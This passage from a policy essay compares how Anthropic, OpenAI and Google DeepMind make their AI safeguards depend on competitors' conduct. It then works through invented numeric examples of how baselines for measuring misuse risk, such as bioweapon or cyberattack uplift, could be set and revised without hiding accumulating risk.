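In February 2026, version 3 built this exception into the policy's structure. Anthropic now separates its own plans, which it expects to achieve whatever others do, from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. It promotes the recommendations but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| Capability | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for every frontier developer |
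|---|---|---|
| Help with known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its current protections or improve on them | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Help with novel weapons | Extend protections at least that strong to more kinds of use, and advise policymakers | Make that argument for well-resourced groups too, probably with much stronger security |
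| Automated AI research | Security research, comprehensive logging, alignment assessments and outside review | Make that argument for every user, including those backed by leading states, and for the company's own insiders |

The gap between the two columns is wider for more advanced capabilities. Anthropic expects to continuously meet the industry standard for known weapons but doesn't guarantee it. For automated research, it expects only to lead the industry in practices that reduce risk, and it can't guarantee how safe AI that advanced would be.

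Anthropic describes its earlier policy as a commitment to reduce its models' risk to acceptable levels "without regard to" whether other developers did the same. That description leaves out the 2024 footnote, but version 3 was still a large change because it reversed the default. Version 2 required the safeguards unless Anthropic invoked an exception, whereas the industry-wide standard in version 3 binds Anthropic only if certain facts about its competitors hold.

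#### The commitments in Appendix A

Appendix A of version 3.4 describes those facts in three scenarios. Two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research.

In the first scenario, Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic will then delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

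In the second case, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have a highly capable model can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. Anthropic will then match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and will delay its own work until it can do so.

The third applies to any model. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safety measure that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

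Appendix A seems safer in one respect, because its three scenarios can only raise Anthropic's standards, whereas OpenAI's clause is useful only for lowering OpenAI's. But OpenAI's strict safeguards stay in place if it can't confirm what a rival is doing, while neither of Anthropic's commitments to delay applies if it can't establish what its rivals are doing. Anthropic writes that in many cases it will lack the information to determine whether a scenario applies.

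The first two scenarios also leave a large gap between them. If a close competitor has weak safeguards, neither scenario applies, because Anthropic has no clear lead and not every competitor is careful. The industry may be in that gap now. In November 2026, Anthropic reportedly determined that it had met the automated-research threshold, though according to Zinner it was still evaluating the implications. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports the company's view that leading American developers are often only a few months apart, and clear evidence of a lasting lead would be hard to find under those conditions. Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider a pause even in cases that Appendix A doesn't cover.

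#### When Anthropic relies on a marginal argument

Separate rules apply if Anthropic concludes that the industry's absolute risk is high but wants to proceed partly because its own systems add relatively little. Its periodic risk report must then compare its capabilities and safeguards with competitors', explain how the comparison affected its assessment, and describe the benefits of proceeding. The report must also describe what Anthropic did to raise public awareness and encourage regulation. If the argument that its systems add little risk plays a major role, the report needs explicit approval from the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has its own oversight role.

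This is stricter in one way than OpenAI's process, in which the board can step in but doesn't have to approve the decision first. However, Anthropic's rules don't require it to stay safer than the competitor it cites.

Anthropic apparently didn't need such an argument for automated research in its August report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low in absolute terms.

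### Google DeepMind's reservation

Google DeepMind made a broader and vaguer reservation in its February 2025 framework. It recommended some mitigations to the industry as a whole, because they would protect society effectively only if all relevant organizations provided similar protection. It also said that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

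This resembles Anthropic's later separation of company plans from industry recommendations, but it doesn't list what Google DeepMind would do regardless of what other developers do. It also lacks OpenAI's conditions, so Google DeepMind could hold back a safeguard without first showing that a particular rival had been careless.

### Why one company's restraint may not be enough

Anthropic justifies version 3 with a collective-action argument. The total risk from AI depends on many developers. If one pauses to build safeguards while others continue without them, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research at the frontier or influence policy. The world could end up less safe than if it had continued. Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

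Restraint can put a developer at a competitive disadvantage. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, which a competitor could avoid by skipping such monitoring. In November 2026, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. If its nearest rival were three months behind, a six-week delay would use up almost half of its lead. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes an October post in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back the Mythos model from February to June.

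But those delays also count against the strongest version of the argument. Anthropic delayed without waiting for every competitor to do the same, so a company can sometimes hold back on its own.

The argument is most convincing for misuse, because someone refused by one model can turn to another. Accidents are different because each developer adds to the total risk. Suppose two developers each have an independent 2% chance per year of losing control of a dangerous model. The chance of at least one such accident in a year is about 4%. If one developer eliminates its share, the total falls to 2%, even if the other does nothing. A careless competitor is therefore a poor reason to weaken safeguards against accidents, unless restraint makes that competitor more likely to take the lead and cause one.

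Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, accepts much of the reasoning about competition but wants an immediate pause in AI research and development, followed by negotiations. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, so it probably requires an international agreement. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing. His proposal is much more cautious than any company's policy, but its fallback still depends on what a competitor does.

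### What the critics object to

Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, has criticized version 3 for abandoning Anthropic's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it can't give enough assurance about risk. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes Amodei's reply, which listed examples of Anthropic's restraint, including very aggressive filtering of biological requests, the delay of Mythos and support for California's SB 53. Mowshowitz agrees that these choices involved sacrifices, though he thinks other considerations left Anthropic little choice in several cases. The examples are good evidence that Anthropic sometimes holds back when no rule requires it, but weaker evidence about what it would do in a closer race, when a binding commitment would matter most.

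Tech Trenches was harsher in June, dismissing Anthropic's offer to slow down if all its competitors did too. It argued that Anthropic would never have to honor the offer because at least one competitor would always refuse. The second scenario in Appendix A has the same weakness, since a single careless competitor is enough to cancel it. Tech Trenches also points out that outsiders can't verify the November delay, because only Anthropic knew the original date.

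Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, responds to the fear of a race to the bottom by saying that companies can also compete to be safer, which he calls a "race to the top". The third scenario in Appendix A is a small example. But by the time he wrote that essay in September, he had concluded that investing in risk prevention was not enough and that developers also had to slow the pace of progress. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, adds that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of developers and the societies that govern them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, more than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

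In practice, each company has to judge its rivals, usually with little evidence and a commercial interest in the answer. Public documents can list a competitor's safeguards without showing how well they work. A company that wants to loosen its own safeguards can read gaps in those documents as signs that the competitor is careless.

METR's review shows how hard such judgments are even with good access. In its August report, Anthropic said its AI progress had accelerated by less than the factor of 2 specified in its threshold. Zinner reports that METR read the unredacted version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's figures, and thought the public version understated the acceleration. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold, although most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking they hadn't. A competitor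 would have had to decide whether Anthropic had a "highly capable" model using only the redacted report.

### Two developers that respond to each other

An invented example shows how a decline could happen. Developers A and B have equally capable models, and equally good safeguards on the public versions reduce the share of novices who succeed from 40% to 10%. Then B weakens its safeguards, and 15% succeed with its model.

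If A only matches B's new level, both stop at 15%. But if each developer treats the other's latest cut as a reason to make an equal cut, B responds to A's move from 10% to 15% by going to 20%, and after six rounds neither has any safeguards left.

The table compares this with two versions of OpenAI's third condition. In the middle column, A always stays 1 point below B, while each of B's cuts is as large as A's last one. In the last column, both developers must stay more protective than the rival they cite.

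| Round | Both match the last cut | Only A must stay stricter | Both must stay stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A 10%, B 10% | A 10%, B 10% | A 10%, B 10% |
| 1 | A 15%, B 15% | A 14%, B 15% | A 14%, B 15% |
| 2 | A 20%, B 20% | A 18%, B 19% | A 14%, B 15% |
| 3 | A 25%, B 25% | A 22%, B 23% | A 14%, B 15% |
| 6 | A 40%, B 40% | A 34%, B 35% | A 14%, B 15% |

The third condition stops the decline, but only if both developers adopt it. In the last column, B breaks the rule with its first cut, perhaps by mistake. A may respond by loosening its safeguards to 14%, but B then can't loosen any further because A is now more protective. In the middle column, A keeps its promise in every round and still ends up at 34%.

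The first condition, that overall risk must not meaningfully increase, constrains A less than one might expect. When A goes from 10% to 14%, novices can already reach 15% with B's model. If all of them would otherwise use B's model, A can truthfully report, in this round and every later one, that it has added nothing. If only half would, each of A's moves adds 2 points, which A might consider too small to be meaningful.

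If A counted B's likely response, it would have to stop at the first round, because its first cut leads, through B's reactions, to a success rate of 35% after six rounds instead of 15%. OpenAI's wording allows this kind of assessment but doesn't require it.

If developers publicly acknowledged each cut to their safeguards, customers and governments could see a pattern after two or three announcements, while most of the safeguards were still in place. Acknowledgment wouldn't prevent any particular cut, and B would learn from it exactly how large a cut to match.

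The example also tests the collective-action argument. If A holds at 10%, 15% of novices still succeed by using B's model, so A's restraint appears to achieve nothing in the first round. But the rate stays at 15% because A doesn't weaken its safeguards further and give B a new cut to match. If B would have kept weakening its safeguards anyway, A's restraint would not have changed the rate among novices willing to switch. A developer that cites a competitor's weak safeguards therefore needs evidence of both what the competitor has already done and how it would respond.

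## How could a baseline be updated without hiding growing risk?

A baseline can be updated safely if the increases in risk that built up under the old one still count toward the total. Otherwise each update resets the total to zero, and small increases can again build up unnoticed.

An evaluator could choose from at least five rules: resetting the baseline periodically, capping the total gain since a fixed start, comparing each model with the resources available today without AI, reporting against several baselines, or limiting absolute risk. Researchers have worked out absolute limits in some detail, while the Frontier Model Forum mentions periodic review of thresholds but gives no rule for it. The comparison below applies the five rules to the earlier series of invented models and doesn't come from any published proposal.

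### The same five models under different rules

In that series, 5% of novices succeed at the start, five models raise the rate to 20%, and a gain of 10 points triggers stronger safeguards. Suppose manuals and equipment also improve, so that the success rate without AI rises by one point with each release, from 5% to 10%.

| Model | Success with it | Gain if the baseline resets after every second model | Gain since the start | Gain over today's no-AI resources |
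|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8% | 3 points | 3 points | 2 points |
| Second | 11% | 6 points | 6 points | 4 points |
| Third | 14% | 3 points | 9 points | 6 points |
| Fourth | 17% | 6 points | 12 points | 8 points |
| Fifth | 20% | 3 points | 15 points | 10 points |

Resetting the baseline after every second or third model never triggers the safeguards, because at 3 points per model the measured gain can't exceed 6 or 9 points. The rule works only with four or more models between resets, and that minimum applies only to steps of this size. Annual resets have the same weakness, because a developer would cross the line only if it released at least four such models a year.

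The fourth model triggers a cap on the total since the start, but 4 of that model's 12 points come from better manuals and equipment. With the no-AI baseline, which excludes those 4 points, the trigger comes one model later.

### Resetting without losing count

The running total mentioned earlier can fix periodic resetting. When the second model becomes the new reference, 6 of the 10 allowed points have already been used, so the fourth model still exceeds the limit, as it does under the cap.

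The practical advantage is that evaluators can compare a new model with a recent one they can still run, without recreating the resources of 2021. But the total is only meaningful if the task stays the same. If the task changes at the reset, testing the reference model on both tasks would at least show how far its scores differ, though testing only one model can't show whether the two scales match everywhere.

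A cap needs less data than the other rules. It requires a trustworthy starting score and the new model's score on the same task with similar people. It also still works if the starting score has to be corrected. If a better study found that the true starting rate was 7% instead of 5%, the five gains would become 1, 4, 7, 10 and 13 points, and the fourth model would still trigger the safeguards. That revision fixes a mistake about the past, whereas replacing 5% with 11% because "people can do more now" hides growing risk.

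### Why the no-AI baseline is attractive and hard to observe

In principle, a present-day no-AI baseline solves both of the main problems with the other baselines. It excludes earlier AI models, so a developer can't raise the baseline by releasing models in small steps or by pointing to a rival's chatbot. It also includes improvements such as better manuals, so evaluators don't attribute those gains to the new model.

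It still hides growth in success without AI. In the table, that rate doubles from 5% to 10%, and none of the increase appears in the last column. This is reasonable if the figure is used only to decide what a developer must do about its model, but a government that saw only this figure would miss a third of the total increase.

This baseline is hard to measure in practice because the participants live in a world full of AI. Blocking chatbots doesn't remove AI-written web pages or what participants have already learned from AI. Suppose these influences raise the control group's score from 10% to 13% in the trial of the fifth model. The baseline would then include some of AI's effects, even though nobody decided to change it. The model's measured gain would fall from 10 points to 7, which is too low to trigger the safeguards.

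An evaluator could report the gain as a range. If non-AI resources have only improved since the start and contamination has only helped the control group, the true no-AI rate lies somewhere between the original 5% and the measured 13%. The fifth model's gain is then between 7 and 15 points. Either assumption could fail, for instance if defenses have improved or people have lost the habit of working without chatbots. The range is also wide enough that the policy would have to specify in advance which end to use.

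Some researchers estimate the no-AI level instead of running the experiment. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) defines its baseline as attackers who make little or no use of AI. Estimation works better for cyberattacks than for biological attacks, because there are plenty of records of cyberattacks from before chatbots.

### Reporting against several baselines

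A developer could publish the comparison with each baseline. For the fifth model, it would report that 20% of novices succeed, which is 15 percentage points above the starting level, 10 above today's non-AI resources and 3 above the previous model. Readers could then work out that 5 of the 15 points came from non-AI resources, 7 from earlier AI models and 3 from the new one.

Each comparison needs its own control group or a stored score. A trial of ordinary size can't detect a 3-point difference, so developers would probably have to rely on test scores to compare a new model with the previous one.

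Reporting the figures doesn't by itself trigger any action. A company could publish all three and then justify its decision by citing the 3. The policy has to specify which figure the decision will be based on before anyone has seen the results.

### Limits on absolute risk

Under an absolute limit, a developer has to keep the likelihood and severity of harm below a stated level. Other industries already use such limits. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* cites American aviation, where failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours.

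An "absolute" limit, though, can apply either to total risk, whatever its cause, or to the increase that AI causes, measured in percentage points or expected deaths instead of as a multiple of the baseline. For dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* generally favors limiting the increase, which still has to be measured against a baseline.

In *Responsible Scaling* (2024), Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues also favor a limit on the absolute increase in risk. They object to a tentative threshold in Anthropic's 2023 policy that a model would reach when the risk from AI misuse was about equal to the risk from misuse without AI. The non-AI risk can fluctuate, and companies could choose among studies that disagree about it. If one study's estimate is 0.3% a year and another's is 1%, using the higher estimate would allow AI to add more than three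 times as much risk.

They suggest borrowing limits from other industries. For events that kill at least 1,000 people, the maximum tolerated risk in one survey ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 billion a year. But they also cite research that puts the existing risk of a biological catastrophe at roughly 1 in 100 a year. If that estimate is even roughly right, total risk exceeded those industries' limits before chatbots existed. A developer therefore couldn't use such a limit to judge its own model, but could use a limit on how much the model increases the risk.

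#### What a risk model has to estimate

Success rates aren't enough to apply such a limit. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* multiplies three quantities:

*expected harm per year = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success*

Suppose that 20 people a year attempt some attack, and that those who complete the novices' task also complete the rest of the attack one time in a thousand. At the starting success rate of 5%, the chance of a successful attack is about 0.1% a year. With the fifth model, it rises to 0.4%. A 0.3% limit on this total chance would trigger at the fourth model, as the cap does.

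An absolute limit accounts for changes in risk that come from something other than the success rate, but a cap on uplift does not. If the first model also led twice as many people to try, the chance would reach 0.32% immediately, although that model adds only 3 points of uplift. If public defenses made the later steps half as likely to succeed, the chance would be only 0.2% even with the fifth model.

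The estimates are very uncertain. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) considers a future AI that would enable another 10% of people with science or engineering degrees to do the critical laboratory work, and would also help with planning. It estimates that, without further safeguards, the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year. The 90% ranges were 0.02% to 1.4% without this AI and 0.15% to 13% with it. Six subject experts and five forecasters who reviewed the work gave median estimates of 0.1% without the AI and 0.6% with it.

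A limit of, say, 0.5% a year falls inside both of Righetti's ranges, so his model can't settle whether the risk is above it in either case. The increase, a ratio of about 7, is more certain than either probability because the two estimates share most of their inputs, such as how many people have the relevant training, and an error in a shared input moves both in the same direction. Unfortunately, the ratio is also the least useful of these figures for estimating how many people might die.

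Because of this kind of uncertainty, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends that companies define acceptable risk first, use it to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds, which they can test more reliably. Risk estimates should inform decisions but not determine them. Setting the limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterward that its risk was acceptable, but also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate.

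#### Why cyber risk is easier than biology

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to convert several companies' thresholds into common minimum thresholds based on expected harm in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. For cyberattacks, they started from an outside estimate of $500 billion in damage a year without AI, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. In an illustrative calculation, they estimated that public access to a model like Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion in harm a year. To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, safeguards would have to cut harmful access to about 1.5% of the public level. They stress that many inputs are their own assumptions, and they left out AI's benefits to defenders, so these figures mainly show how the method works.

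They also propose a much simpler trigger that doesn't depend on the dollar figures. A model would need stronger safeguards once it could complete a whole simulated network attack at least some of the time under fixed test conditions. This is a capability threshold with a baseline of zero, since no model before 2026 had completed such an attack.

They could not set an equivalent minimum for biology. Sophisticated attacks are so rare that the number of attempts, their chance of success and the resulting harm are all hypothetical. Experts can estimate what an imaginary attacker would have achieved without AI, but nobody can check their estimates against real cases.

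Waiting for a track record wouldn't help much. If the true risk of some catastrophe were 0.3% a year, the chance of getting through 50 years without one would be 86%. If the risk were 1.5% a year, five times as high, the chance would still be 47%. So 50 years without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence for the lower figure.

### A baseline stated as a probability

Expert forecasts are one way to fill that gap. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters, most of whom the Forecasting Research Institute invited for their strong records in forecasting tournaments. Participants estimated the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how that probability would change if AI reached certain capabilities.

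| Condition | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None stated | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five expert teams on a virology troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a particular virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The safeguards in the last row would remove about 90% of the risk that the AI in the row above added. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports similar answers from the generalist forecasters.

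The 0.3% is an unconditional forecast for 2028, so it includes whatever AI progress the experts expected by then and is not a no-AI baseline. Most of them expected the relevant capabilities to arrive between 2030 and 2040, but OpenAI's o3 model matched the best team on the virology test in April 2025, within months of the survey. Taken literally, the experts' answers then implied a risk closer to 1.5%.

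The experts might not have accepted that update. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a later survey of 77 forecasters that was connected with the laboratory trial of 153 novices described earlier. The o3 result was already public, yet the median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%. The comparison is imperfect because the panels were different and the later question also counted outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage. But it suggests that people don't necessarily raise their estimates when a condition they once called alarming is met.

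They did respond to the trial itself, in which AI helped less than they had predicted. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and 9 raised them. The median fell to 0.2%. This baseline was updated openly, with the old figure, the new figure and the reason for the change all published.

It also shows why a policy should state what happens to its limits when a baseline changes. If the limit were twice the baseline, revising the baseline from 0.3% to 0.2% would lower the limit from 0.6% to 0.4%. If the limit were 0.3 points above the baseline, it would fall from 0.6% to 0.5%. A limit of 0.6% on the total would not change. An upward revision would raise the first two limits, which might give a developer an incentive to make one.

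The disagreement among forecasters was much larger than the revision. In the first round, the middle half of the 77 estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. A median hides most of that disagreement, so a government that adopted such a baseline would need to publish the spread too.

### Which rule suits which decision?

A cap on the total gain since a fixed starting point seems the best default for triggering safeguards. It needs few measurements, and small increases always count toward the cap. Comparison with a no-AI control group can help check whether the model caused the gain.

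Open-weight releases need two comparisons. The first is how much risk a new model adds beyond existing open-weight models, which shows what withholding it would achieve. The second is how much risk all the releases have added since the start. This total should never be reset to zero, because nobody can recall the earlier models. An absolute limit also has to account for the form of release. Anterola and colleagues multiply a model's expected harm by an exposure factor, which is 1 for ordinary public access through the developer's servers, lower for restricted access, and possibly higher for open weights, since users can copy and modify them. If the factor for open weights were 1.5, for example, a model that adds $0.8 billion of expected harm as a hosted service would add $1.2 billion as a download, so only the hosted version would meet a $1 billion limit.

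Governments should hear about growing risk earlier, whatever its cause. Anderson-Samways and colleagues criticized Anthropic's 2023 policy for mentioning contact with governments only for a narrow set of emergencies, and recommended alerts at a lower level of risk. For example, a developer could notify the government when half of the 10-point allowance has been used, which would happen with the second model. A false alarm at that stage would do little harm compared with unnecessary restrictions on a product.

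People planning public defenses need to know the total risk, including the risk from rival models and non-AI tools, because an attacker can use all of them. The uplift from one company's model is a poor guide for this planning. Forecasts with and without a particular defense are more useful. However, the headline figures from Williams and colleagues combine DNA screening with safeguards on AI models, so they don't show what screening alone would achieve.

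### Who should set and revise a shared baseline?

The Frontier Model Forum argued in June 2025 that shared practices across the industry would help in choosing a baseline. It warned that individual developers might be unable to sustain a fixed standard without industry-wide or international standards. It described one approach in which developers keep their safety standards at least as strict as the industry's current level and share enough information about their safeguards, publicly or privately, for others to do the same.

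The information sharing would be valuable under any rule, since developers now have to guess how well their rivals' safeguards work. The first half of the suggestion is weaker, because "the current level" is a moving baseline. If several companies loosened their safeguards, the rest could loosen theirs and still keep the promise. Setting the minimum at the level on a stated date, and letting it rise but not fall, would prevent that.

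There is broad agreement that companies shouldn't decide alone how much risk is acceptable. Even the Forum, whose members are AI developers, says the final decision requires public discussion and suitable governance. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* calls regulators the most legitimate bodies to set risk limits. It also points out that the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which have intelligence about who might misuse them. Anderson-Samways and colleagues would accept either a government body, such as NIST or its British counterpart, or an industry body such as the Forum.

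Anterola and colleagues want a common minimum that companies could exceed, with a shared way of measuring it. Outsiders could already check parts of such a minimum for cyber risk, but nobody could enforce it. They note that California's SB 53 penalizes a developer for breaking its own framework, not for missing a shared standard. They think the European Code of Practice or a successor to SB 53 could make the minimum enforceable, together with an oversight body that can demand audits.

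None of these proposals contains a full procedure for revising a baseline. A sensible one might have a government decide how much risk is tolerable and a technical institute measure the baseline, as the British and American institutes already do when they compare models' cyber capabilities. Revisions would take place on dates fixed in advance, never during a decision about a particular model. For at least one round of assessments, developers would report results against both the old and new baselines, so that readers could see whether the revision alone had moved a model below the threshold.
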